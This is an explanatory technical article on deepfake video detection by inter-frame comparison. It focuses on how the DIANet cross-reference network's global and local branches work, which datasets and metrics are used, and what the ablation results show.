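# Detecting deepfake videos by comparing neighbouring frames: cross-reference networks and related methods

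## Why might the frames of a manipulated face video fail to match?

A deepfake video is one in which software, usually a neural network, has replaced or altered somebody's likeness. The datasets researchers built around 2019 to study these videos contain two kinds of face manipulation. Face swapping puts one person's face onto another's head, keeping the head's original pose and expression. Reenactment keeps the person's identity but changes what the face does. *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes it as making one person's face mimic another's expressions and head movements. For example, a reenacted politician still looks like the politician, but the mouth forms words that someone else spoke.

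A video is a sequence of still frames, commonly 30 per second, and most face-manipulation tools altered each frame separately. A real face changes smoothly from frame to frame because all the frames show the same physical head, but a face generated separately for each frame may not. Some detectors therefore compare the frame under examination, called the target frame, with a nearby frame from the same video, called the reference frame. One of them, the Dynamic Inconsistency-aware Network (DIANet), compares the whole face and also the eyes, nose and mouth.

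### How the tools build a fake

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Inconsistency-aware DeepFake Video Detection*, the paper that introduced DIANet, reduce the typical manipulation to three steps:

1. Software splits the video into frames, finds the face in each one and crops it out.
2. A trained model alters each cropped face.
3. The software blends each altered face back into the frame it came from.

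A ten-second clip goes through this about 300 times, and nothing in the procedure carries information from one frame to the next.

*Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how common face-swapping programs work. The program locates landmarks on the face, such as the outlines of the eyes and mouth, and uses them to rotate and scale the face into a standard position. The aligned face goes into an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder network rebuilds a picture from it. The program trains one encoder on everyone's faces and a separate decoder for each person. The code therefore comes to hold things that vary within any face, such as expression, and each decoder supplies one person's looks. To swap faces, the program encodes the original face and feeds the code to the donor's decoder, which produces the donor's face with the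 original expression. The program then warps this face back to the original position, trims it with a mask based on the landmarks and smooths the border.

Small errors can enter at several of these points, and they differ from frame to frame. If the landmark detector puts the corner of the mouth a pixel too far left in one frame and a pixel too far right in the next, the pasted face shifts too. To reduce this flicker in the fakes they generated, Li and colleagues ran the landmark positions through a Kalman smoother, which estimates a steady path from noisy measurements. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring Temporal Coherence for More General Video Face Forgery Detection* that slight changes in noise, lighting or motion between two input frames also often make the image model's outputs flicker.

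The three-step account describes the tools available when it was written. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Generation and Detection*, describe a gradual shift from generating single images to modelling video over time. A generator that makes all the frames together may not leave the same trace.

### Jitter, texture and ordinary movement

Position jitter occurs when the synthetic face shifts relative to the rest of the head between frames. Suppose a head turns slowly, moving about two pixels per frame. The ears, hair and neck come from the original footage and keep moving smoothly. If a landmark error places the synthetic face three pixels too high in one frame, the eyes, nose and mouth jump relative to the ears, then jump back a thirtieth of a second later. In *Spatiotemporal Inconsistency Learning for DeepFake Video Detection*, Gu, Ding and colleagues (2021) showed this kind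 of movement by taking the same vertical strip of pixels from every frame and placing the strips side by side. The strips formed smooth bands for the real video and ragged ones for the fake. The example was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the jitter is.

The other mismatch is in texture. Hu and colleagues observe that manipulation tools often produce different fake textures at the same spot in adjacent frames. The shadow beside a nostril might be crisp in one frame and smeared in the next, though the nose has not moved. Many detectors align faces before comparing them, which can remove much of a jump by the whole face, and with it some of the evidence of manipulation, but changes in texture remain.

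A difference between two frames does not by itself prove that a video has been manipulated. Real people talk, blink and turn their heads, shading moves across a cheek as it turns, and video coding introduces errors that vary from frame to frame. In a genuine interview, the largest difference between consecutive frames will probably be at the mouth, because the person is talking. A detector therefore needs to find inter-frame inconsistency, which is a change in a face between frames that natural movement, lighting or video coding does not explain. Conversely, a fake of somebody sitting still may contain many pairs of frames that match almost perfectly.

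Zheng and colleagues note that the training data do not mark where the incoherence occurs. A network trained only on the labels "real" and "fake" can end up relying on any difference between the two, including a blurred border visible in a single frame.

Detectors such as DIANet compare feature maps rather than raw pixels. A feature map is a grid that an image network computes from a picture, with a vector (a list of numbers) at each position. DIANet turns a face image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 29 by 29 positions with 256 values at each, so neighbouring positions are roughly eight pixels apart. Subtracting raw pixels picks up even tiny eyelid movements. The vectors tend to change less with such movements, and training can tune them to the task.

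### The collections of fakes

Most of this research trains models on FaceForensics++ (FF++), which Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) built from 1,000 YouTube videos. They altered each video with four methods, producing 4,000 fakes. They also screened the clips by hand for nearly front-facing, unobstructed faces, because the manipulation tools failed or left strong artifacts on the rest. Faces in FF++ are therefore easier to track than those in much of the video that circulates online.

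The four methods do not all treat frames as separately as the three-step account suggests:

- **Deepfakes** is a specific face-swapping tool as well as the general word, and it works with autoencoders as described above.
- **FaceSwap** also swaps identities, but with computer graphics. It fits a 3D face template to the landmarks, renders it with the donor's texture and blends it in.
- **Face2Face** is a graphics-based reenactment system. It builds a 3D model of the person from the first frames, tracks expression, pose and lighting through the rest, and transfers another person's expression frame by frame.
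- **NeuralTextures** performs reenactment with a learned texture of the person and a rendering network, and it relies on Face2Face's tracking.

Face2Face and NeuralTextures both reuse one model of the person throughout a video, which should keep some properties of the face consistent between frames. Rössler and colleagues changed only the mouth region in the NeuralTextures fakes, so comparing the eyes between frames should reveal little evidence of manipulation.

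FF++ comes in three grades. RAW is the uncompressed output. HQ, also written c23, is lightly compressed with the H.264 codec and looks nearly identical to RAW. LQ, or c40, is heavily compressed, which removes much of the fine detail. The best of the original baselines, an image network called XceptionNet that classified one frame at a time, reached 99.26% accuracy on RAW, 95.73% on HQ and 81.00% on LQ. Comparing frames can add very little on RAW, so later papers focus on the compressed grades.

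Celeb-DF v2, a collection used mostly for testing, holds 590 real videos of 59 celebrities and 5,639 face swaps. Li and colleagues raised the resolution of the synthetic faces, corrected colour mismatches, improved the masks and smoothed the facial landmarks to reduce flicker. The smoothing removes some of the jitter that certain detectors rely on.

The preview of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, known as DFDC-preview, contains 5,214 clips. Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019), in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*, used 66 paid actors and two face-swapping methods that they deliberately left undisclosed. They degraded two of every three test clips, each in one of three ways, by lowering the frame rate to 15 per second, reducing the resolution to a quarter, or encoding the clip at lower quality. The lower frame rate affects frame comparison because a gap of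 ten frames then spans two thirds of a second instead of one third, and a real face can change considerably in that time.

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one collection, usually FF++, and test it on another whose fakes come from different tools.

### Reading the scores

The usual measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher fake score than a randomly chosen real item, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose a detector scores two real videos 0.2 and 0.6, and three fakes 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The fakes at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher than both real videos, and the fake at 0.4 scores higher than only the one at 0.2. The fake ranks higher in 5 of the 6 possible pairs of one fake and one real video, so the AUC is 83%.

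AUC depends only on the ranking, while accuracy also depends on a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same detector gets three of the five videos right, or 60%. Neither figure reflects how rare fakes are among the videos people upload. Dolhansky and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting each false alarm 100 times when computing precision, the share of flagged videos that are fake. A detector that catches 90 fakes and wrongly flags 10 real videos has a precision of 90% before that correction and about 8% after it.

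Papers also differ in what they rank. For frame-level AUC, every frame counts as a separate item. For video-level AUC, the researcher first combines the frame scores of each video, normally by averaging them:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Here p₁ to p_T are the scores of the T frames and P is the score of the video. *Face2Parts* (2026) and *Celeb-DF++* (2025) report both measures. *Celeb-DF++*, a successor to Celeb-DF, samples 32 frames from each video for its evaluation.

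Frame-level and video-level AUC can differ for the same detector. For example, if the three frames of a real video score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and those of a fake score 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the fake frame ranks higher in 8 of 9 pairs, so the frame-level AUC is 89%. The videos' average scores are 0.3 and 0.7, so the video-level AUC is 100%. Averaging usually helps because it cancels errors that vary from frame to frame, but it can hurt when the manipulation shows in only a few frames, because the other frames lower the average.

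Li and colleagues chose frame-level AUC so that different ways of combining frames would not affect the comparison. Zheng and colleagues reported video-level AUC and averaged the predictions of the image-based methods to match. Both choices are defensible, but the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. The Celeb-DF v2 scores that Hu and colleagues list for older detectors match Li and colleagues' frame-level results, including 65.3% for XceptionNet trained on HQ video, so a later video-level score above 65.3% does not by itself show a better detector.

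### From single frames to sequences

XceptionNet in FF++ is a frame-based detector. It classifies each frame separately, and the results are averaged to classify the video. A temporal detector processes several frames together. Some early temporal methods looked for one specific behaviour. Li and colleagues describe a 2018 method that looked for missing blinks, on the reasoning that the portraits used to train face-swapping models seldom show closed eyes.

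Güera and Delp (2018) used a more general design. They extracted features from each frame with a convolutional network, the standard kind of image network, and passed them to a recurrent network. A recurrent network reads its inputs in order and updates a running summary after each one, so in principle it can detect when one frame does not follow from the previous one.

Sabir, Cheng and colleagues (2019) developed the idea in *Recurrent Convolutional Strategies for Face Manipulation Detection in Videos* by training both networks jointly and covering Face2Face and FaceSwap as well as Deepfakes. They argued that the tools do not enforce consistency over time, so flaws within frames should also appear as inconsistent features across frames. They aligned the faces to remove shifts, in-plane rotation and changes of scale, and compared results from one input frame and from five on the LQ version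 of FF++.

The results only partly support their summary that a sequence beats a single frame. With alignment and their better image network, using five frames instead of one raised accuracy on Face2Face from 87.18% to 93.21%, and a recurrent network that processed the frames in both directions reached 94.35%. Using five frames added 0.3 points on Deepfakes and lost 0.3 on FaceSwap, differences too small to mean much. Without alignment, five frames beat one in only two of six comparisons. Extra frames seem to have helped mainly when alignment had removed ordinary head motion, and mostly on Face2Face.

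The recurrent design was familiar enough that *Deepfake Detection using Spatiotemporal Convolutional Networks* (2020) included it as one of several. It remained doubtful whether recurrence worked better than simply averaging frame scores. Gu and colleagues found that general-purpose video networks often did worse than XceptionNet with averaged frame scores. On the HQ Deepfakes videos, two such networks scored 92.9%, while XceptionNet scored 98.9%. A recurrent network scored 99.6% on those videos but did worse than XceptionNet on HQ FaceSwap.

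Temporal detectors have improved since these results were published, but processing many frames still doesn't guarantee accurate detection. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026), which tested eight video-level detectors, reports that AltFreezing reached an AUC of only 77.54% on a set of face swaps that Google and Jigsaw released in 2019. Zheng and colleagues' network still scored high on face videos but much lower on general video content.

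Hu and colleagues argued that recurrent detectors took in a sequence of frames but ignored the inconsistency between adjacent ones. Their network, DIANet, explicitly compares adjacent frames.

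## How does a cross-reference network compare two frames?

DIANet takes two face pictures from one video and estimates the probability that one of them, the target frame, is fake. A feature extractor converts each picture into a feature map. The cross-reference module (CRM) then combines the two maps into one, and a small classifier scores the combined map.

The CRM is the new part of the design, and its two branches run in parallel. The global correlation branch (GCB) relates every position of one face to every position of the other. The local association branch (LAB) relates only the two eyes, the nose and the mouth. The sizes below are given in *Dynamic Inconsistency-aware DeepFake Video Detection* or follow directly from sizes given there.

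| Stage | Size |
|---|---|
| Cropped face, for each frame | 3 × 224 × 224 |
| Feature maps V₁ (target) and V₂ (reference) | 256 × 29 × 29 each |
| GCB: affinity matrix A₁₂ | 841 × 841 |
| GCB: output W₁ | 256 × 14 × 14 |
| LAB: four pooled regions, for each frame | 4 × (256 × 14 × 14) |
| LAB: output L₁ | 256 × 14 × 14 |
| Joined map X₁ | 512 × 14 × 14 |
| Classifier output | 2 |

The paper's equations, text and diagram disagree in a few places, and some of the disagreements affect what the module could detect.

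### From a video to two feature maps

Hu and colleagues extract the frames with OpenCV, a common image-processing library, and run a face detector called RetinaFace on each one. RetinaFace tests 102,300 candidate boxes for a picture of 640 by 640 pixels. Where it finds a face, it predicts the exact box around it and five points: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *RetinaFace*, marked these points by hand on about 84,600 training faces and found that learning to predict them also made the network slightly better at finding faces.

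The LAB needs boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, but RetinaFace supplies only points, and Hu and colleagues do not say how they turn the points into boxes. The size of the boxes matters because a tight box around the mouth contains mostly lips, while a loose one includes part of the chin and cheeks, where a face swap has also replaced the skin. RetinaFace also processes each frame separately, so even in a genuine video the boxes can shift by a pixel or two between frames.

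For each target frame, the program picks a reference frame at random between 5 and 15 frames away, which is a sixth of a second to half a second at 30 frames per second. It crops both faces and resizes them to 224 by 224 pixels.

The feature extractor is a variant of ResNet, a widely used family of image networks in which each block adds its input back to its output. It has five blocks of three convolutional layers each, which slide small learned filters over a picture or feature map and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. Both frames go through the same extractor, so identical pictures produce identical feature maps. If the extractors differed, the same number could represent different things in the two maps, and comparing a vector from one frame with a vector from the other would mean little.

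A standard ResNet would end with a much coarser map than DIANet's, which has 29 by 29 positions with 256 values each. In *Non-local Neural Networks*, Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017) list the sizes inside an ordinary ResNet-50. A 224-pixel frame becomes 56 by 56 positions with 256 values each, then 28 by 28 with 512, and finally 7 by 7 with 2,048. At 7 by 7, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, and an eye would take up one or two of them. DIANet's map matches none of these stages, so its extractor must be a modified ResNet that keeps more spatial detail.

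### Scoring every pair of positions

The GCB first flattens each feature map into a table with 256 rows, one for each value, and 841 columns, one for each position (29 × 29 = 841). It then computes the affinity matrix:

A₁₂ = V₁ᵀ Q V₂

Here V₁ᵀ is V₁ with its rows and columns exchanged, and Q is a 256 × 256 table of weights that the network learns in training. The entry in row i and column j of A₁₂ is a similarity score between position i of the target face and position j of the reference face. Each frame has 841 positions, so A₁₂ contains 841 × 841 = 707,281 scores.

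If Q is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each score is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying them value by value and adding up the results. Training can move Q away from the identity, so that some of the 256 values count more than others, or a value in the target frame is matched with a value at a different position in the reference frame's vector.

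A toy case with two positions and two values per position shows what the scores look like. The target frame has an eye with the vector (1, 0) and a mouth with (0, 1). In the reference frame the eye is still (1, 0), but the mouth has become (0.2, 0.6). With Q as the identity, the scores are:

| | Reference eye (1, 0) | Reference mouth (0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Target eye (1, 0)** | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Target mouth (0, 1)** | 0 | 0.6 |

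If the mouth had not changed, the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The change lowers the similarity between the two frames' mouths from 1 to 0.6 and raises the similarity between the target's eye and the reference's mouth from 0 to 0.2.

The drop to 0.6 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a dot product depends on the length of the vectors as well as their direction. The new mouth vector has length 0.63 and the old one has length 1, but their cosine similarity, which ignores length, is 0.95. Most of the drop therefore comes from the features becoming weaker, which ordinary blur might also cause. If the mouth's vector had instead grown to (0, 2), the score would have been 2, higher than the score of 1 for an unchanged mouth.

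The paper's text and diagram give different sizes for Q. In the text, Q is C by C, where C is the number of values per position, so 256 by 256. In the diagram, the linear layer is HW by HW, where HW is the number of positions, so 841 by 841. The text is probably right, because Q multiplies vectors of 256 values and only a 256 by 256 matrix fits the equation. An 841 by 841 layer would mix positions instead, and could learn rules tied to particular places in the crop. *See More, Know More* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same equation to find the main object in a video, with 512 values per position and a 512 by 512 weight matrix.

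### From scores to a weighting of the target face

The classifier never receives the 707,281 scores. The GCB uses them to compute what the paper calls attention summaries:

Z₁₂ = V₁ A₁₂

Attention is the general name for operations of this kind, in which a network computes a weighted sum of vectors and takes the weights from similarity scores. Written out for a single column, the equation is

z_j = a_1j v_1 + a_2j v_2 + … + a_841,j v_841

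where v_1 to v_841 are the vectors of the target frame and a_ij is the score between target position i and reference position j. Each column z_j therefore adds up *target* vectors but belongs to a *reference* position. Hu and colleagues describe Z₁₂ as the summaries for V₁, the target frame. In the convention of Lu and colleagues, V₁A₁₂ would be the summary for the other frame. A summary for the target frame would add up reference vectors, weighted by how well each one matches a given target position.

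In the toy case, the column for the reference mouth is 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.6), which reconstructs the reference mouth vector from the target's eye and mouth vectors. The reconstruction is exact only because the two target vectors are at right angles and have length 1.

Another feature of the equations is that no softmax acts on the scores before the sum. A softmax converts a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest number getting the largest weight. Lu and colleagues apply one to their affinity matrix, so each summary draws mostly on the best-matching positions. Without it, the multiplications can be regrouped:

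Z₁₂ = V₁ (V₁ᵀ Q V₂) = (V₁ V₁ᵀ) Q V₂

*Efficient Attention* (2018) uses this regrouping to reduce the computation that attention needs, and proves that the two orders give the same result when the scores are only divided by a constant. With a softmax, the regrouped order only approximates the original result.

The regrouping shows that DIANet's global comparison multiplies every reference vector by the same 256 by 256 table, V₁V₁ᵀ (and by Q). This table records which feature values tend to occur together in the target face, but not where. The branch therefore doesn't need to compute the 841 by 841 scores, and it doesn't match individual positions in the target face with individual positions in the reference face. In the toy case, swapping the eye and mouth of the target frame would leave Z₁₂ unchanged. DIANet's code includes a softmax that the paper leaves out, which would restore the selection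 of good matches, but the swap would still make no difference.

The positions of the target face come back in the next step. The GCB applies N learned filters to V₁ and another N to Z₁₂:

Gⁱ = V₁ gⁱ + bⁱ

Hⁱ = softmax(Z₁₂ hⁱ + cⁱ)

for i from 1 to N. The gⁱ and hⁱ are filters, and bⁱ and cⁱ are constants that training also sets. Each Gⁱ is a map of the target face showing how strongly one filter responds at each position. Each Hⁱ is a heatmap. The branch multiplies each map by its heatmap, position by position, stacks the N products and shrinks the result by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window:

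W₁ = MaxPool(G¹ ⊙ H¹, …, Gᴺ ⊙ Hᴺ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. Hu and colleagues do not state N, but it should be 256, because W₁ has 256 channels (separate layers of the map) and pooling does not change the number of channels. Pooling reduces the 29 by 29 positions to 14 by 14, to match the output of the LAB.

Suppose the toy case has one pair of filters, each of which picks out the second value. Gⁱ is then 0 at the eye and 1 at the mouth. The second values of Z₁₂ are 0 and 0.6, and a softmax over the two positions gives 0.35 and 0.65. The products are 0 and 0.65, and max pooling keeps 0.65. If the mouth had not changed, the second values would have been 0 and 1, and the result would have been 0.73. Training would have to adjust the classifier to treat the lower result as a sign of a possible fake.

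The classifier could not learn this reliably from one number. If the two frames are identical and the mouth is a little fainter in both, with the vector (0, 0.93), the same calculation gives 0.64. A perfectly consistent pair therefore produces nearly the same output as an inconsistent one. With 256 filter pairs, the classifier has much more information and may be able to separate the two cases, but the calculation alone does not separate them.

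In the toy calculation, the heatmap value at position j depends on the *reference* vector at position j and multiplies the *target* feature at position j. So despite its name, the global branch ends by comparing the same place in the two crops. This is reasonable while the head stays still, but if the person turns during the half second between the frames, position j may show the corner of the mouth in one crop and the cheek in the other.

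The paper also does not specify whether the softmax runs over positions or over the N maps. The word "heatmap" suggests positions. If so, each heatmap's 841 values add up to 1 and average about 0.001, so W₁ could start out much smaller than the LAB's output, and the classifier would have to learn larger weights to use W₁.

### Comparing the eyes, nose and mouth

The LAB starts from the same V₁ and V₂ and extracts the four boxes by region pooling (RoIPooling). This divides each box's part of the feature map into a 14 by 14 grid and keeps the largest value in each cell, so boxes of any size end up with the same dimensions.

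An eye box 56 pixels wide and 40 pixels high covers about seven by five positions of the feature map, so the 196 cells of its 14 by 14 grid would hold only about 35 different vectors, repeated several times. Pooling makes all the regions the same size, but it cannot add detail that the extractor has discarded.

Region pooling also affects which flaws the branch can detect. The detector places a box around the mouth in each frame, so if a landmark error in the fake shifts the mouth by a few pixels, the box moves with it and the two pooled mouths may look the same. Texture changes remain after pooling, which suits the LAB because Hu and colleagues designed it to catch mismatched textures. Position jitter is more likely to reach the classifier through the GCB, which works on the whole crop.

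Flattening and joining the four regions gives 4 × 14 × 14 = 784 positions for each frame. In the notation below, r₁ holds these vectors for the target frame and r₂ for the reference frame. The branch computes a relation matrix between them, uses it to form a weighted sum and adds that sum to r₁:

v = softmax((Ω_θ r₁)ᵀ (Ω_φ r₂))

r₁′ = r₁ + Ω_z(g(r₁) v)

Ω_θ, Ω_φ, Ω_z and g are learned layers that transform the vector at each position separately. On this reading, v has 784 × 784 = 614,656 entries, each scoring one target position against one reference position. A piece of the left eye in one frame gets a score against every piece of both eyes, the nose and the mouth in the other.

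The paper itself writes the transposes in a different order and gives v the size 256 × 784 × 784. Taken literally, this means that each of the 256 channels has its own relation matrix, so the branch compares single numbers instead of whole vectors. Each pair of frames would then need about 157 million scores, and a training batch of 32 pairs would take about 20 gigabytes to store at four bytes per score. A single matrix is therefore more plausible, but the printed size is consistent with the other shapes in the text and may describe what the code does.

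The last step adds r₁ back through a residual connection, as in ResNet. The LAB therefore passes the target frame's own features through, and the comparison only modifies them. If Ω_z became zero during training, the reference frame would have no effect on this branch.

As in the GCB, the sum inside the brackets adds up target vectors but assigns the results to reference positions. This mix-up matters less here because each box follows its part of the face, so position 10 in the mouth grid shows roughly the same piece of the mouth in both frames, even if the head has turned a little.

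In the last step, the branch splits r₁′ back into its four regions (left eye, right eye, nose and mouth) and adds them cell by cell into one 14 by 14 grid, L₁. The addition keeps the output small but loses track of which region each value came from. If a feature is 0.3 higher than usual in one cell of the left eye and 0.3 lower than usual in the same cell of the mouth, the two deviations cancel in L₁. Joining the four grids side by side would have avoided this, but would have more than doubled the size of the classifier's input.

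### The classifier and its training

Stacking L₁ and W₁ gives X₁, which Hu and colleagues call the inconsistency map. It has 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels. The classifier applies one convolutional layer to X₁ and then averages over positions, which leaves 512 numbers. Three fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output, turn these into 1,024 numbers, then 1,024 again, then 2. A softmax converts the last two into p₀ and p₁, which add up to 1. During training, dropout switches off random units so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them.

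The final score is

Y = p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

and a value near 1 means that the target frame is probably fake. Since p₀ and p₁ already add up to 1, Y is simply p₀.

Averaging over positions removes information about where on the face a change occurred, so the fully connected layers cannot use it. Any distinction that depends on location, such as counting a change around the mouth as weaker evidence of a fake than one on the forehead, has to come from the earlier layers, which could learn to recognise mouths.

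The training loss is binary cross-entropy, averaged over the two outputs:

Loss = −½ Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], for i = 0 and 1

A fake frame has the label (y₀, y₁) = (1, 0) and a real frame has (0, 1). For a fake, the two terms of the sum are log p₀ and log(1 − p₁). These are equal because p₁ = 1 − p₀, so the loss simplifies to −log p₀. The loss is 0.11 when the network gives a fake a p₀ of 0.9, 0.51 when p₀ is 0.6, and 2.30 when p₀ is 0.1. Hu and colleagues minimise the loss with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after every batch, at an initial learning rate of 0.001.

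The loss contains no term for inconsistency, so the network can still rely on flaws within a single frame. The target frame's features reach the classifier through both branches. r₁ passes through the LAB almost directly, and the GCB outputs a reweighted version of V₁. In the tests on heavily compressed video, removing the whole CRM lowered AUC by only about two points on average, so the extractor's single-frame features already accounted for most of the performance.

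### What "inconsistency" means in this design

DIANet makes its "inconsistency map", X₁, by weighting and partly summing the target's features, whereas some other networks subtract one frame from the other. With subtraction, two identical frames give a map of zeros, and any other result marks a change. In DIANet, two identical frames still give an X₁ full of non-zero numbers, so a visualisation of X₁ would not by itself show where two frames disagree. The name "inconsistency map" describes what the designers wanted the classifier to find in X₁.

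The name of W₁, the "structure similarity map", can also be confusing because it sounds like the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of image quality. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two pictures using a fixed formula that needs no training, and gives 1 when the patches are identical. W₁ comes from learned filters, has no fixed scale, and does not take a known value when the frames match.

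The module also receives no information about time. Its inputs are the two feature maps and the coordinates of the boxes, so it does not distinguish a gap of 5 frames from a gap of 15, even though a speaking mouth changes more over the longer gap. It does not estimate how the face moved between the frames. The classifier has to learn from labelled examples how much change is normal for the mixture of gaps that random selection produces at the frame rate of the training videos.

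The network may still work despite these gaps. A classifier with well over a million weights can learn subtle patterns in similarity-weighted features, and a person who blinks between the two frames produces a different pattern from a swapped face whose skin texture flickers. But only experiments, not the equations, can show whether the classifier has learned to use such patterns.

### Older designs with the same parts

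The equations of the LAB are close to those of the non-local block, which Wang and colleagues introduced to help networks classify videos. A convolution combines only neighbouring positions, so relating a ball in one frame to the same ball in a later frame takes many layers. A non-local block instead computes the response at each position as a weighted sum over all positions:

yᵢ = (1/C) Σ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) g(xⱼ)

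where f scores the similarity between positions i and j, g transforms each vector, C is a normalising factor, and the sum runs over all positions j. In the most common version, the weights are a softmax of dot products between two transformed copies of the features. The block then adds its input back: zᵢ = W_z yᵢ + xᵢ.

The LAB has the same layers as a non-local block, with the same labels, θ, φ and g, each a 1 × 1 × 1 convolution. Wang and colleagues give four time steps of 14 by 14 positions, or 784 in total, as a typical input to a non-local block, and the LAB has the same number, from four face regions of 14 by 14. A non-local block relates a single set of features to itself, even when that set spans several frames. The LAB instead compares features from two different frames, and all the vectors it sums come from the target frame.

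Wang and colleagues found that the exact form of f made little difference to accuracy, and that the softmax was not essential. This makes the missing softmax in the GCB less worrying, but their task was recognising actions, which depends on broad relations between people and objects. Detecting a fake may depend on small differences in skin texture.

The idea goes back to non-local means, an older method for removing noise from photographs. It replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels whose surroundings look similar, wherever they are in the picture. The method was designed to find matching areas and smooth away the differences between them, whereas a deepfake detector needs to keep those differences.

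The GCB is closest to co-attention, which Lu and colleagues used to outline the main object in a video without human hints. Their network computes an affinity matrix S = V_bᵀ W V_a from two frames and uses it to form attention summaries. A distracting object that appears in only one frame has no good match in the other, so the summaries help the network ignore it. On DAVIS16, a standard set of test videos, the average overlap between the predicted and true outlines was 71.3% without co-attention and 80.5% with it.

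Lu and colleagues multiply each summary by a learned gate with values between 0 and 1, then stack it with the original features, so information from the other frame reaches the output directly. DIANet uses its summary only to make heatmaps for the target's features, then drops it. Lu and colleagues also average over several reference frames at test time, while DIANet uses one. Their overlap score on DAVIS16 was 77.6% with one reference frame, 79.7% with two and 80.5% with five.

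The term "cross-reference" appeared earlier in *CRNet* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a network for few-shot segmentation, the task of outlining a kind of object after seeing only a few labelled examples. Its cross-reference module takes a labelled picture and an unlabelled one, both containing, say, a sheep. It averages each picture's feature map over all positions to get one number per channel, then turns these numbers into importance weights between 0 and 1. It multiplies the two pictures' weights channel by channel, so a channel with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a joint weight of 0.72, while one with 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.18. The module then scales both feature maps by the joint weights, which favours channels that are active in both pictures.

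Like DIANet's CRM, this module uses one image to decide which features of another to emphasize. The two share a name, but their mechanisms are mostly different because this module never compares positions.

DIANet cites none of these three papers, so the evidence for this ancestry is the similarity of the designs. The evidence is strongest for co-attention. The affinity matrix has the same form, both papers use the phrase "attention summaries", and both cite the same 2012 paper on tracking objects in images when they introduce attention. DIANet does cite the Pixel-Region Relation Network (Shang, Xie and colleagues, 2021, *PRRNet*), a detector of manipulated faces in single images by an overlapping group of researchers. That network models relations among pixels and regions, and DIANet's two branches apply a similar division to two frames.

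*Face Forgery Video Detection via Temporal Forgery Cue Unraveling* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that still relates consecutive frames by cross-attention, and adds a mask that is triangular in time. Such a mask normally lets each frame draw on itself and earlier frames but not on later ones. This gives the comparison a direction in time, which DIANet's lacks.

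## Which parts of the cross-reference network improve detection?

DIANet's equations do not show whether the network learned to use differences between frames. To find out, Hu and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed or changed one part of the network and measured how the score changed. Newer detectors have since passed DIANet's overall scores, but these 2021 results are still the only direct evidence on which parts of the module matter.

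### What each branch adds

The main ablation switches the GCB and the LAB on and off, using the heavily compressed LQ videos of FF++. The scores are frame-level AUC in percent.

| Version | Deepfakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither branch | 98.60 | 94.02 | 97.46 | 83.51 | 93.40 |
| GCB only | 98.71 | 94.35 | 97.71 | 84.76 | 93.88 |
| LAB only | 97.48 | 91.22 | 96.29 | 82.01 | 91.75 |
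| Both branches | 99.27 | 95.91 | 98.79 | 87.57 | 95.39 |

Without either branch, the classifier uses only the target frame's feature map. Adding only the GCB raises the average by about half a point, adding only the LAB lowers it by 1.65 points, and adding both raises it by two points. The four versions rank in the same order for every type of fake, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. This would be stronger evidence if Hu and colleagues had trained a separate network for each type, but they do not say whether they did.

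They attribute the poor result of the LAB alone to the information it discards, and the box sizes support this. If each of the four boxes covers about 35 positions of the feature map, the branch keeps 140 of 841 positions, or about a sixth of the face crop. It discards the forehead, cheeks and jaw, along with much of the border where a swapped face meets the original skin. A drop of 1.65 points is small for that much lost information. Each feature vector also reflects the pixels around its position, so the boxes probably still carry some information about the skin next to them.

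When the GCB supplies the whole face, the LAB no longer lowers the score, and it adds 1.5 points to the GCB's score alone. The LAB's boxes follow the eyes, nose and mouth when the head turns, whereas the GCB's last step compares the same place in the two crops. Fakes may also vary most in these parts of the face. *Generalizing Deepfake Video Detection with Plug and Play Video Level Blending* (2025) reports that frame-to-frame inconsistencies appear mainly in the facial organs, and that compression damages their features less than those of skin. That would help explain a gain on LQ video.

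NeuralTextures gains the most, 4.06 points, but it also had the most room to improve. The share of pairs of one fake and one real frame that the network ranks wrongly falls from 16.5% to 12.4% for NeuralTextures, a cut of about a quarter, and from 2.5% to 1.2% for FaceSwap, a cut of about half. The module removes a smaller fraction of these errors on NeuralTextures than on any other type of fake.

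The ablation lacks an easy control in which the network gets the target frame as both target and reference. The module adds layers and weights as well as a second frame, and the LAB passes the target's own eyes, nose and mouth to the classifier a second time. Some of the two-point gain could therefore come from the larger network and the repeated facial features. If the version with a duplicated frame had scored well below 95.39%, the gain would clearly have come from comparing frames.

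The feature extractor and classifier already reach 93.40% without the cross-reference module. Hu and colleagues describe this as similar to common networks such as XceptionNet, but XceptionNet scores 89.3% in their own comparison on LQ. If the two figures are comparable, the feature extractor and classifier account for about four points of DIANet's lead over XceptionNet, and the cross-reference module for about two.

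### The eyes, the nose and the mouth

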